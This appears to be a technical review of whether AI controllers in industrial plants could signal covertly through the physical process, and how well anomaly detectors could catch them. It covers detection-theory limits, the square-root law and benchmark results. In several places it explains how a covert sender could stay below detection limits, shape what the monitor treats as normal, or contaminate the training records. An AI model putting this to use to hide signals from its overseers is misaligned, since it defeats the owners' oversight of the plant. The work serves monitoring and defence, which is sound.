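Controllers could end up signalling simply because it makes the plant run better. The mathematician Hans Witsenhausen gave the classic example in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968). Control theorists already knew that for a single controller with a linear plant, bell-curve noise and a penalty that rises with the square of the error, the best rule is linear, meaning the controller's response is proportional to what it measures. It was natural to expect the same for two controllers that share a goal but measure different things.

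Suppose that an upstream controller knows exactly how far a quantity is from its target, but has to pay for every adjustment. A downstream controller can act for free, but it has a noisy sensor and does not know what the upstream controller saw. In symbols:

z = x + a

y = z + n

average cost = average of [k²a² + (z − b)²]

Here x is the original error, a is the upstream controller's adjustment, and z is the error that remains. The downstream controller reads y, which is z plus sensor noise n, and subtracts a correction b. The number k sets how heavily upstream adjustments count towards the cost. The objective for both controllers is to minimize the average cost.

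In a standard test case, x has a standard deviation of 5, n has a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.2. If the upstream controller does nothing, the downstream controller relies on its noisy reading, and the average cost is 0.96. If the upstream controller removes the whole error, the average cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Proportional rules between these extremes do no better than about 0.96.

Witsenhausen found a better rule, in which the upstream controller moves the error to +5 or −5, whichever is closer. These adjustments cost about 0.40 on average. The downstream controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, and noise of this size almost never causes a mistake, so it can remove nearly all the remaining error. The total cost is therefore also about 0.40, less than half that of the best proportional rule. The upstream controller's adjustment also signals the plant's state to the downstream controller.

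The benefit depends on the downstream controller not knowing what the upstream controller knows. If the downstream controller knew x, or if its sensor had no noise, the upstream controller could do nothing and the cost would fall to zero. An owner who cuts the data link between two controllers with a shared goal may therefore give them a reason to signal through the plant, even though neither has anything to hide.

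This result describes the best rules but does not show that an AI would find them. Witsenhausen knew the whole problem and designed both rules together. The controllers act only once, whereas a real control loop repeats and gives the downstream controller more readings to average. The problem also has no watcher, and the rule is not designed to hide the signal. Anyone who plotted z would see two clusters instead of a bell curve.

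Later work made the link with learning a little stronger. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli (2001) trained neural networks on Witsenhausen's problem and reached a cost of about 0.17 with rules that also moved the error towards a set of distinct levels. Training the networks to reduce the cost was enough to produce this signalling convention. But this was still a one-step mathematical problem with a shared goal, and the researchers trained both rules together.

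### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far has tested whether a learned controller signals through a realistic physical plant. The operators' published results cover energy, water, temperature and product quality. A model that also passed on information could have produced the same figures, so they don't show whether any model did. Dineen and colleagues tested for hidden communication, but in text. The experiments on valves, power lines and the robot arm used physical processes, but people wrote the signalling code.

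A suitable study could begin in a simulator like those at Meta and ENEOS, with two controllers that share a reward and cannot exchange data. The hard part would be deciding what counts as signalling, because any competent downstream controller responds to changes that an upstream valve causes and will usually do better if it learns how that valve behaves. The researchers would have to show that the upstream controller moved the valve differently because the downstream controller was there to respond, and that the difference gave the downstream controller information it could not have learned from ordinary operation.

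## How small a signal can a detector find in principle?

A detectable signal has no fixed minimum size. A detector with an exact model of a plant's noise can find any signal, however weak, if the signal continues at the same strength for long enough. A sender can respond by signalling more and more faintly over time, and theorists have worked out how large a message this allows. But nobody knows the noise in a working plant exactly, and most of the published limits depend heavily on that knowledge.

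### False alarms and misses

A detector takes a record of readings and decides whether it contains only noise or noise plus a signal. A false alarm is a report of a signal that isn't there, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. We write α for the probability of a false alarm and β for the probability of a miss.

An alarm that ignores the readings and goes off at random 1% of the time has a false-alarm rate α of 0.01 and a miss rate β of 0.99. These add up to 1, as they do for any other form of guessing. For a perfect detector, the sum is 0.

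How low the sum can go depends on how differently the readings behave under the two explanations. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures that difference. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

D = average of ln[P(x)/Q(x)], over readings x that follow P

If P and Q are identical, the ratio is always 1 and D is zero. The relative entropies of independent readings add up, so doubling the number of readings doubles the total.

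Amihood and Cohen (2022), in *Covertly Controlling a Linear System*, combine two textbook results to get a limit on every possible detector, including any that nobody has invented yet:

α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

With D = 0.02, the sum cannot fall below 0.9, so even the best detector is only slightly better than guessing. With D = 0.5, it cannot fall below 0.5. Once D reaches 2, the right-hand side is zero and the formula no longer limits how accurate a detector can be. We can therefore use the formula to prove that a signal is hard to find, but not that it is easy to find.

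### A worked example

Suppose a tank's level sensor has independent errors that follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one millimetre. The watcher wants to know whether the level has risen by a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. A single reading is almost useless, because it contributes only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the relative entropy.

Averaging helps. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n millimetres, so it settles down as n grows. The watcher raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. To keep false alarms to 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations above the normal level. To keep misses to 10%, it must also be 1.28 of them below the shifted level. Both conditions hold when

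n = ((2.33 + 1.28) / 0.1)² ≈ 1,300

At one reading a second, that takes 22 minutes. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many readings, or nearly an hour and a half.

No detector does better than averaging on this problem, so comparing averaging's error with the general limit shows how tight that limit is. After 100 readings, D is 0.5 and the formula gives a lower limit of 0.5 on the sum of errors, while averaging achieves 0.62 at best.

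In real water levels, the noise in successive readings is correlated, because sloshing and temperature changes last longer than a second. Suppose that each noise value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and that the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of a long average is then larger by a factor of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19, so the watcher needs about 24,700 readings, which takes close to seven hours.

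Correlation can also help the watcher. If each noise value is usually close to the last, the watcher can predict the next reading with only a small error, and a quick change stands out against that error. A known shift of the same size that reversed direction every second would take only about 70 readings to detect. A watcher should therefore test both long averages and prediction errors, because each can reveal changes that the other would miss.

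Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when the test runs continuously. Repeated around the clock, the 22-minute test would run about 66 times a day, and a single healthy sensor would set off a false alarm every day and a half on average.

### When the watcher doesn't know what to look for

In the example, the watcher knew which quantity to measure and the exact size and direction of the shift. A shift that carried a message would vary. If the watcher knew the pattern, it could reverse the sign of the readings wherever the pattern went down and then average as before. With independent noise, it would still need only 1,300 readings. Chan and colleagues gave the defender a similar advantage in their drone experiments by telling it the encoding.

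Suppose instead that the watcher has a list of a million combinations of quantity and pattern, and will accept a 1% chance that any of them gives a false alarm. Each test can then have a false-alarm rate of at most one in a hundred million. The watcher now needs about 4,750 readings, or 80 minutes of data. This is less than four times the earlier number, so searching a long list is practical if the right pattern is on it.

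Detection is much harder without a usable list. A random-looking message gives the watcher no pattern to match, but it makes the readings scatter slightly more. If it moves the level by a tenth of a standard deviation in unpredictable directions, it adds 1% to the variance. To detect that increase with the same error rates, the watcher needs about 260,000 independent readings, or three days at one per second. Detecting a random-looking signal half as strong would take 16 times as long, whereas halving a known shift would only quadruple the time.

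This test also depends on knowing the ordinary variance to better than 1%. If the variance drifts by a few per cent when the weather or a pump's speed changes, the watcher can't tell the drift from a signal, and collecting more readings won't help.

### The square-root law

A sender who wants to stay hidden for longer has to signal more faintly. As a result, the length of a message hidden in known noise can grow only with the square root of the number of times the channel is used, which is called the square-root law. If a sender uses the channel 100 times as many times, the hidden message can be only 10 times as long.

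A weak, random-looking signal that increases the noise variance by a fraction ρ adds about ρ²/4 per use to the relative entropy, which measures the detector's evidence. But the information that reaches the receiver is proportional to ρ. Over 100 times as many uses, ρ must fall to a tenth of its former value to keep the total relative entropy the same. The receiver then gets a tenth as much information per use, but ten times as much in total.

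Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the largest hidden message, in bits, as approximately

B = (σ₀² / σ_B²) × √(δn) / ln 2

Here n is the number of uses, δ is the largest relative entropy the sender can allow, σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the watcher's test, and σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise. The formula becomes exact only as n grows without limit, so it is a rough guide for any real record.

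Suppose the watcher and the receiver have equally noisy readings, and the sender wants to keep α + β at 0.9 or above, which means δ = 0.02. If the sender uses the channel once a second, it can send at most about 60 bits in a day, or seven characters of text, and about 600 bits in 100 days. A sender that sent 60 bits every day would exceed the 100-day limit tenfold, and a watcher that tested all 100 days together could reduce α + β to about 0.3. After a year, the watcher could reduce it to about 0.06. Plants therefore have a reason to keep detailed records for months and test them as a whole.

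*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) shows that the square-root law does not require bell-curve noise. It proves a general upper limit on the length of a covert message, which depends on the shape of the noise distribution. By its formula, noise with occasional sharp spikes (a Laplace distribution) allows a message at most 41% longer than bell-curve noise does. Noise that is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range allows no covert message, because any added signal would sometimes push a reading outside the range and prove that a signal was present.

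Their other assumptions matter more for a plant:

- The noise values are independent of each other and of the message, and they always follow the same distribution. Readings from a tank are usually correlated, and their scatter changes with the plant's operating conditions.
- The watcher knows that distribution exactly.
- The sender and receiver share a long enough secret key. The watcher knows their method of signalling but not the key.
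- The receiver and the watcher see the same readings. An outside receiver with a microphone would not fit this description.

Two AI controllers that have never been allowed to communicate would have difficulty agreeing on the key. They might get a shared secret from their common training, but an owner with copies of both models may have that secret too.

Bouette and colleagues note that the square-root law may not hold if the watcher is unsure of the noise distribution. Amihood and Cohen recount earlier work in which, under such uncertainty, the length of a hidden message could grow in direct proportion to the number of uses of the channel. In the 60-bit example, the signal adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the noise. A plant's staff are unlikely to know the ordinary variance that precisely, so an owner could not rely on the limit of 60 bits a day.

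In other respects, the law overstates what the sender can achieve. A real valve sticks and moves in steps, so it may not be able to make movements as small as the law requires. The receiver would also have to separate the message from correlated noise and changing delays, which the simple model leaves out.

### What the watcher can subtract

A good watcher removes everything it can predict from its readings before testing them. Ahmadi and colleagues worked out how much this helps. They model a radio link that carries a faint hidden signal on top of ordinary public traffic. They assume the watcher has all the information it could physically obtain, including the timing, the calibration data and the rules of the hidden signalling, except for any secret key. The watcher subtracts its best estimate of the public traffic and tests the residual.

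The variance of that residual has two parts:

σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e²

The first part of the residual's variance, σ_W², comes from noise in the watcher's own receiver, and the second, σ_e², comes from errors in the subtraction. The maximum hidden payload is proportional to their sum, so a watcher that halves the variance also halves the maximum payload. An owner who instead limited how often the sender could use the channel would have to cut the number of uses to a quarter to get the same reduction. In one case that Ahmadi and colleagues computed, the two parts were equal, so subtraction errors accounted for half of the maximum payload.

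The equivalent in a tank is to predict the level from the flows in and out. Suppose the level has a variance of 4 square millimetres, and measured flows explain 3 of them. A detector with only the level data must find a signal against the full variance of 4. With the flow data and a good plant model, the remaining variance is 1, and the formula's limit falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

The result is harder to apply to the AI's commands than to the water. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases in which the subtraction removes part of the hidden signal. That could easily happen if a watcher learned to predict a controller from records made while it was already signalling, because the model would treat the signal as normal behaviour. They also assume that the sender has no hiding place in the public traffic that the watcher doesn't know about. But an AI controller chooses its own visible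 behaviour, and if some of its ordinary choices are unpredictable, the watcher has no fixed noise to compare them with.

If a sender can shape what counts as normal, the amount of information it can hide may grow in proportion to time, rather than to the square root of time as the square-root law predicts. An engineer can recompute a PID controller's commands and subtract them from the observed commands, leaving almost no residual. With an AI controller, the watcher can predict the physical response to a command fairly well, but may be much less able to predict the command itself.

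### Limits on hidden sabotage

Control theorists have studied the related question of how much an attacker can change a plant's behaviour without being caught. Their results cover feedback, which the communication models leave out. However, the attacker in this work usually wants to do damage, and there is usually an honest controller to compare it with.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a linear plant whose noise follows a bell curve. The honest controller estimates the plant's state with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with new readings, and it may use any detector. The paper calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector does better than guessing. For less stealthy attacks, it uses ε, a limit on the average relative entropy the attack creates per time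 step.

For a plant with one sensor, their limit on the damage comes from solving

d − 1 − ln d = 2ε

The filter's prediction error can increase by at most d − 1, as a fraction of the residual's ordinary variance. This limit is about 21% when ε = 0.01 and about 2% when ε = 0.0001, so an attacker who wants to leave a hundredth of the evidence can do only about a tenth of the damage. A strictly stealthy attacker can't make the estimates any worse.

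That last result limits lost performance, which reassures an owner worried about sabotage. But it does not limit the number of bits sent, and a sender may not need to cause any damage. The proof also relies on the honest controller knowing which command it issued. If the controller itself is signalling, somebody else would have to work out what the command should have been.

Bai and colleagues show that evidence of an attack can come from correlation over time between residuals that should be independent, or from a change in the residuals' distribution at each moment. A detector looking for signals will miss the correlation if it only checks whether each residual is too large.

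Khazraei and Pajic (2022) point out in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that if stealth is defined by a fixed limit on relative entropy per time step, the total can keep growing, so a detector that watches for long enough may eventually find the attack. Their own definition limits the total for all time. Their paper deals with falsified sensor readings, but the same distinction applies to signalling. A sender that transmits at a constant rate in known noise keeps adding evidence, while the square-root law describes a sender that keeps the total evidence fixed.

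### Unstable and stable systems

Amihood and Cohen ask whether somebody could secretly control a system at all. Their model is one line long:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + z(k) − u(k)

The state x might be how far a water level is from its normal value. The number a sets how much of that distance carries over to the next step, z is random noise, and u is the secret control. The watcher sees x perfectly and has to decide whether anyone is applying u.

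If a is greater than 1, the system is unstable and any deviation grows unless something corrects it. With a = 1.1, a deviation grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. A watcher can therefore detect a secret controller that keeps the system steady by waiting until the state should have diverged and seeing that it hasn't. This test is little help to a plant owner who installed the controller, because the owner already knows that something is keeping the plant steady and wants to know whether it is doing anything else.

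If a is between 0 and 1, deviations die away by themselves, which leaves more room to interfere. Amihood and Cohen prove that somebody can change a to a slightly larger value, b, and stay hidden for a limited time. Under their formula, a can rise from 0.9 to 0.904 for about 450 readings while the sum of the watcher's error probabilities stays above 0.9. If the sum can fall to 0.5, a can rise to 0.964, but the guarantee then lasts for only about 30 readings. A controller that makes crude corrections, using only the sign of x, is detectable even in a stable system, because the watcher can subtract a times the previous state from each new one and find that the remainder has too much energy.

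Their result on a single intervention is the most relevant to signalling. Suppose that somebody resets a stable system once, replacing its current state with a random one that is typical of normal operation. The reset breaks the usual link between one reading and the next, but the system then carries on as before. The relative entropy is at most

D = ½ ln[1/(1 − a²)]

This formula does not depend on the length of the record. With a = 0.9, D is 0.83 and the sum of the watcher's errors cannot fall below 0.36, even if the watcher knows when the reset would have happened and watches for years. The formula describes a reset rather than a message, but the same reasoning should apply to any brief action whose effects die away. Long records therefore do little against a sender that acts only once, though they help against one that keeps signalling.

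### Changes that leave no trace in the plant's state

Some deviations can go undetected forever. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a plant as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action set the probabilities of the next state. An honest controller chooses each action, but a dishonest actuator may carry out a different one. The controller sees every state but not what the actuator did.

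Over an unlimited time, the actuator escapes detection only if its behaviour leaves all the probabilities of moving from one state to another unchanged. In one example, two actions lead to the same two states with the same probabilities, 80% and 20%, but the first action earns a reward of 5 and the second earns 4. An actuator that always substitutes the second action for the first reduces the plant's performance, and no analysis of the states can reveal it. Whether such substitutions are possible depends on the plant. In another example, every change of behaviour alters the probabilities and is eventually detectable.

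This is a serious loophole for sabotage but a narrower one for signalling. If every possible message leaves the probabilities unchanged at every step, a receiver that sees only the states learns nothing either. It would need to observe something else that differs between the actions, such as electricity use or noise. An owner can narrow the loophole by recording more than the states the control system needs. For example, if two pumps fill a tank equally fast, the water level may not show which one ran, but a power meter could easily tell them apart.

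Santi and colleagues also compare a watcher that knows how the actuator would misbehave with one that does not. If the behaviour is known and changes the probabilities, the chance of missing it falls exponentially as the record gets longer. A watcher without that knowledge has to draw a boundary around normal behaviour and raise an alarm when what it observes falls outside. A wider boundary gives fewer false alarms, but a small deviation can stay inside it indefinitely. Their analysis covers very long records and leaves shorter ones to future work.

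### What "provably covert" means

Herzberg and Kfir called the channel from their corrupt actuator provably covert, meaning that no *efficient* detector could find it. Cryptographers make similar claims about ciphers, which an opponent could break in principle but not with any realistic amount of computing. The limits based on relative entropy, by contrast, apply even to a detector with unlimited computing power.

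Such a proof depends largely on the comparison with an honest device, which Herzberg and Kfir also use for their corrupt sensor. It must assume that honest devices produce the kind of noise described and that the watcher sees only the outputs the proof considers. If it relies on a secret key, as proofs based on limited computing power usually do, the key must also stay secret. A better algorithm would not help the watcher if these assumptions hold, but a measurement that breaks them might, such as a recording of the actuator's motor when the proof considers only the process readings.

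The sensor result is consistent with the square-root law, which applies to a sender that adds a signal to noise it does not control. A corrupt sensor produces the noise that hides its message, so watching its output for longer may not reveal the message. The owner would do better to replace the sensor or examine its hardware and software.

An AI controller falls between these cases. The sloshing in the tank and the errors of an honest sensor come from outside the controller, so a watcher can measure that noise separately and use it as a reference. But the controller itself produces the irregularities in its commands. Anyone trying to prove that those commands did or did not contain a covert signal would first need a precise account of what an honest controller would have done.

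## How well do detectors work in real plants?

In tests on data from real plants, some detectors catch nearly every reading of a large deliberate disturbance, while others catch almost none. Detectors that do well on a simulator often do much worse on a real process, and the scoring method can change a result as much as the choice of detector. None of the plant datasets in these tests contains a covert signal, so the scores do not measure how often a detector would catch one.

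### Patterns with innocent causes

Limits from detection theory usually assume that the watcher knows the plant's noise. In a working plant, that noise includes regular patterns that can look deliberate.

A sticking valve can look like a covert signal. Suppose friction holds the valve still while the water level is slightly low. The controller's running total of the error grows, raising the command until the valve breaks free and jumps too far. The level is then too high, and the same happens in reverse. The flow can switch between two values at regular intervals for weeks, much as it would if somebody were sending a two-symbol code. A sensor on the valve stem would reveal the cause by showing that the valve stood still while the command changed.

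Badly tuned loops oscillate too. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and requires another. A neighbouring loop on the same pipe or steam supply picks up the oscillation and reacts after a delay, so the two controllers can seem to be exchanging signals.

Ageing sensors produce slower patterns. If a level sensor reads a little lower each week, the controller lets in more water to compensate. The reading stays at its setpoint, and the log shows the valve gradually opening for no visible reason.

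Valves respond to demand for water or cooling, which varies with the time of day, the weather and the working week. An observer without the demand data sees only valve movements that recur at the same hours.

Human operators are the hardest case because their adjustments are deliberate. An operator may lower a setpoint slightly before a delivery or at the end of a shift, and may or may not record the reason in a logbook. A test for signs of intention could correctly classify the change as deliberate but wrongly attribute it to covert signalling.

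Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* that automatic feedback control partly hides faults, because it holds the controlled quantity near its target and pushes the effects of the fault into the flows and heating that the controller adjusts. They ran a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, where sensor noise was 0.5 to 2%, compared with roughly 0.1% in a popular simulator. Some of the plant's normal behaviour would have looked abnormal to an outsider.

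### A simulator and a sodium loop

The most useful test for this question is in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026). Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels, and on a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143.

The detectors learned normal behaviour from undisturbed recordings. Blakely then altered copies of the recordings to imitate nine kinds of attack. The simulator had the equipment for seven of them. Each detector's threshold allowed it to flag at most 0.1% of the unaltered readings. At one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, this limit allows about three false alarms a day. A 1% limit would allow about 29.

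Each attack came in four tiers of severity:

- Tier 1 draws its values from a distribution fitted to the channel's own normal variation. By design, it is hard to tell from ordinary operation.
- Tier 2 spreads them more widely but keeps them inside the channel's permitted range.
- Tier 3 concentrates them near the ends of that range.
- Tier 4 widens the range itself.

On one simulator channel that Blakely describes, normal readings have a standard deviation of about 5% of the permitted range. Tier 1 disturbances have the same spread, while tier 2 disturbances have a standard deviation of about 17%. Blakely's main detection figures are for tier 2, where disturbances on this channel have more than three times the normal spread. Even tier 1 disturbances are large for covert signalling, since the shift in the earlier worked example was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

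The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2. The classical family includes principal component analysis (PCA), which models how a plant's readings normally move together and flags combinations that break the pattern. The neural family has two networks, one trained to reproduce normal readings and one trained to predict them.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
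|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Growing sensor noise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Related channels moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as new | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

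Results were similar for the two disturbances that could be run only on the sodium loop: the best classical detector scored 100%, and the neural ones scored 12% or less. Two other families of detectors, which learn how the plant's quantities depend on one another, also lost most of their success on several disturbances when moved from the simulator to the loop.

The excellent classical results in the table come from choosing the best of four detectors separately for each disturbance. Plant operators don't know in advance which disturbance they will face, so they would have to run several detectors at once. If four detectors each raised three false alarms a day, together they could produce up to 12 a day.

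The low figures for neural detectors may understate how well they work. They count individual readings, and Blakely warns that a detector can flag few readings and still detect the disturbance. A rate of 12% is 120 times the false-alarm budget, and operators might well notice that increase over a few hours.

No detector in the table caught any of the replayed readings. They are genuine readings from the same plant, so a detector that only compares each moment with past data has little basis for flagging them.

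Detectors also have blind spots that follow from what they measure. One classical detector responds to how fast readings change. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between successive readings, and on the sodium loop this detector did no better than chance at recognising one, at any tier. It did slightly worse than chance on sensors frozen at an abnormal value, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. PCA separated those frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.

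Ordinary limit alarms were little help. They raised no false alarms, but for a typical disturbance they caught nothing in the first three tiers and only about 11% of readings in the fourth. They also cover only sensors, not an actuator's commands.

### What the setpoint result means

Of the nine disturbances, the small setpoint changes most resemble covert signalling. Blakely made them infrequent and plausible as operator actions, yet the best classical detector flagged every disturbed reading on both processes. This is encouraging for plants whose setpoints rarely change, such as the sodium loop. Blakely divided the loop's record into 2,796 segments and labelled any segment with an operator's setpoint change as transient. Only 3.4% were transient.

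An AI controller could make setpoint changes part of normal operation. Google's cooling system chose new actions every five minutes, and a detector trained on its records would treat frequent changes as normal. A further change would stand out less, so Blakely's 100% result might not hold.

The disturbances were also made by editing a recording, so the rest of the plant did not respond to an altered setpoint or valve command. Blakely does not know whether this made them easier or harder to find, because editing removes some clues and makes others larger. The disturbances were not adjusted in response to the detectors, so the rates do not apply to an opponent who can test signals against the detectors.

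The comparison cannot show that the simulator's artificial data caused the gap, because the two plants also run different processes. The detectors' ranking changed less between the plants than their detection rates did, but with the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs still switched order. The order changed even more between disturbances within the same plant. The best detector for known attacks might therefore not be the best one for covert signals.

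In the April 2026 slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely described the worry behind the tiers, which is that changes may add up even though each stays within the plant's limits, and the detector may never receive a reading that looks wrong.

### Gradual faults in a distillation plant

Most other studies report an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged readings that really were abnormal. Recall is the share of abnormal readings that the detector flagged. The score is

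F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It reaches 1 only when both are perfect, and a very low value of either one pulls it down.

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep neural networks, on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on their own distillation plant. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and ran with three liquids. The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, and no method scored above 0.718 with any liquid.

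They attribute the gap mainly to how faults develop. In the simulator, a fault usually begins as a sudden step and lasts for the whole test. In the plant, clogging and drift built up over tens of minutes, often within normal variation, while the control system compensated for part of the effect. They also cite an earlier finding that an untrained neural network can score above 0.93 on the simulator, which suggests that a high score there is very weak evidence that a detector works.

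These results partly conflict with Blakely's. In the distillation plant, the best neural method for each liquid averaged 0.62 and the best classical method 0.56, whereas Blakely found the neural family weakest on the sodium loop. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method and allowed it up to 24 hours of computing, while Blakely ran only two neural detectors, each in a single configuration. The choice of score also matters, because in the supporting information to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, the classical methods have the highest average area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. Recommending one family on this evidence would be premature.

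Even the modest scores from the plant slightly overstate how well the detectors work. In the tests with a mixture of butanol and water, 41% of the readings came from faults. A constant alarm would therefore have perfect recall and 41% precision, for an ordinary F1 score of 0.58. The 30 methods averaged 0.54. The comparison is rough, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that is lower when a single alarm covers several faults. But a constant alarm is useless to a plant, so a measure on which it can score this well is a poor guide for the staff who must answer the alarms.

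### Attacks smaller than the noise

Many security studies use data from the SWaT water treatment plant and WADI, a connected water distribution testbed. Researchers recorded each system in normal operation and then attacked it themselves.

Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, built a detector around a digital twin, a running model of the plant. It works in four steps:

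1. The model learns from a week of normal SWaT data, or two weeks of WADI data, how commands and past readings determine the next readings.
2. A Kalman filter predicts each new set of readings, and the detector records the residuals.
3. The detector compares the last 60 residuals with normal ones, using relative entropy. This takes account of their average, their spread and the way they vary together.
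4. It raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold that only 1% of attack-free windows exceeded.

The twin's F1 scores were 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, slightly higher than a leading neural detector's 0.825 and 0.602. On SWaT, the twin's precision was 0.910 and its recall 0.766. It was also much faster, taking 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor compared with 75 for the neural detector. In a slow attack on a tank's level, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, about half the time the neural detector took.

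Kreso and colleagues attribute the lower WADI score partly to three of its 15 attacks, which changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. Their claim that this "fundamentally" limits the recall of any detector not trained on examples of attacks is too strong, because averaging can reveal shifts smaller than the noise. For example, a steady shift of half a standard deviation is nearly four times the uncertainty in the average of 60 independent readings.

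The detector's design may also have contributed. WADI has 127 residuals at each step, and 60 sets of readings are too few to establish how 127 quantities vary together. A longer window would help, but Kreso and colleagues chose 60 after trying windows of up to 240 readings and finding that the length made little difference to the score. Even 240 readings would be a very short record of a faint signal that lasts for days.

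### How scoring rules change the result

The same method can score very differently on the same testbed. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 score of 0.23 for PCA on SWaT. Kreso and colleagues report 0.65, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.81.

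Much of the difference probably comes from procedure. Woo and colleagues took some of their comparison figures from older papers. Ozbek and colleagues chose each threshold using labelled attacks, which a real plant rarely has. They also split the data for PCA at random, so a test reading could come immediately before or after a training reading.

A rule called point adjustment can inflate scores much further. If a detector flags one reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. One attack on SWaT lasted about ten hours, or about 36,000 readings at one per second. An alarm that flagged 0.1% of readings at random would flag about 36 of them, and point adjustment would raise its recall on that attack from 0.1% to 100%. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does not use the rule and cites earlier work that showed how it distorts comparisons.

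Counting whole attacks is reasonable for some purposes, because an operator needs only one good alarm per attack. But false alarms also need to be counted as whole events. If they are counted one reading at a time, the score will favour a detector that goes off often.

### When normal behaviour changes

A threshold works only as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did when the threshold was set. Shi and colleagues scored the recorded residuals of five published detectors by how far they departed from each detector's normal pattern. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data from SWaT. In the later recording, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, and the fifth flagged 1.3%.

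Staff learn nothing from an alarm that sounds most of the time. Shi and colleagues do not identify the physical cause of the frequent alarms, but changes in equipment, settings or operating conditions can make an old reference unsuitable. Blakely's tests would not have revealed this problem because the disturbed periods fell within the detectors' training period.

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the detector's idea of normal. Shi and colleagues tried this on the three testbeds SWaT, WADI and HAI, the last of which links industrial equipment to a simulated power plant. With five detectors, that made 15 combinations. They measured the chance that a random attack reading would score higher than a random normal one:

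- With no updates, the average chance was 75.1%.
- With updates for every combination, it was 75.9%.
- With updates only where a simple check suggested that the old reference no longer fitted, it was 80.9%.

They ran the check on each complete recording, so a plant could not apply it in quite the same way as events unfolded.

Updates can also teach a detector to treat an attack as normal operation, as happened with some detectors during the ten-hour attack on SWaT. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent helped in some cases and failed in others. A covert sender might never cause frequent alarms, so the updates might never pause.

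The original training data can be contaminated too. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on normal data plus attack readings equal to 1% of that data. Four of the detectors that had scored highest on clean data lost at least half of their F1 score. One, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, fell from 0.85 to 0.34. PCA never lost more than 0.05, even when the added readings reached 10%.

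Covert signalling could make this problem harder, because an AI controller that had signalled since its first day would leave no clean records to learn from. Ozbek and colleagues kept their threshold-setting and test data clean, so even PCA's stability does not show that it could cope without clean records. An owner would need records from before the AI took over, or from periods when a simpler controller ran the plant.

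### Most alarms would be false

A detector that checks one reading a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false flags daily.

The share of flags that are real also depends on how rare signals are:

real share = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose one window in 10,000 contains a signal, and a detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In a million windows, it finds 90 of the 100 signals and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags are real.

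Attacks are common in the benchmarks, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be where attacks are rare. According to Woo and colleagues, attacks make up 12% of the test readings in SWaT, 6% in WADI and 4% in HAI. At SWaT's 12%, the precision and recall that Kreso and colleagues report on that dataset imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If attacks made up one reading in 10,000 and the detector had the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall from 91% to about 0.7%.

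For half of the flags in the 90% example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.009%. Alternatively, staff could investigate only windows that a second test also flags. If that test were independent and had the same recall and original false-alarm rate as the first, nearly 99% of the joint flags would be real. But tests in the same plant are rarely independent, because a sticking valve may set off both. If the second test also went off for one in ten of the first test's false alarms, only about 45% of the joint flags would be real. A second test therefore helps most when it relies on different evidence, such as a motor's power draw alongside the water level.

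False alarms also tend to cluster. Eighty-six flags might be noise scattered across a day, or they might come from one valve that stuck for a minute and a half. Staff can deal with the stuck valve much faster, so a plant should set its false-alarm budget in separate episodes as well as in flagged readings.

### No benchmark contains covert signalling

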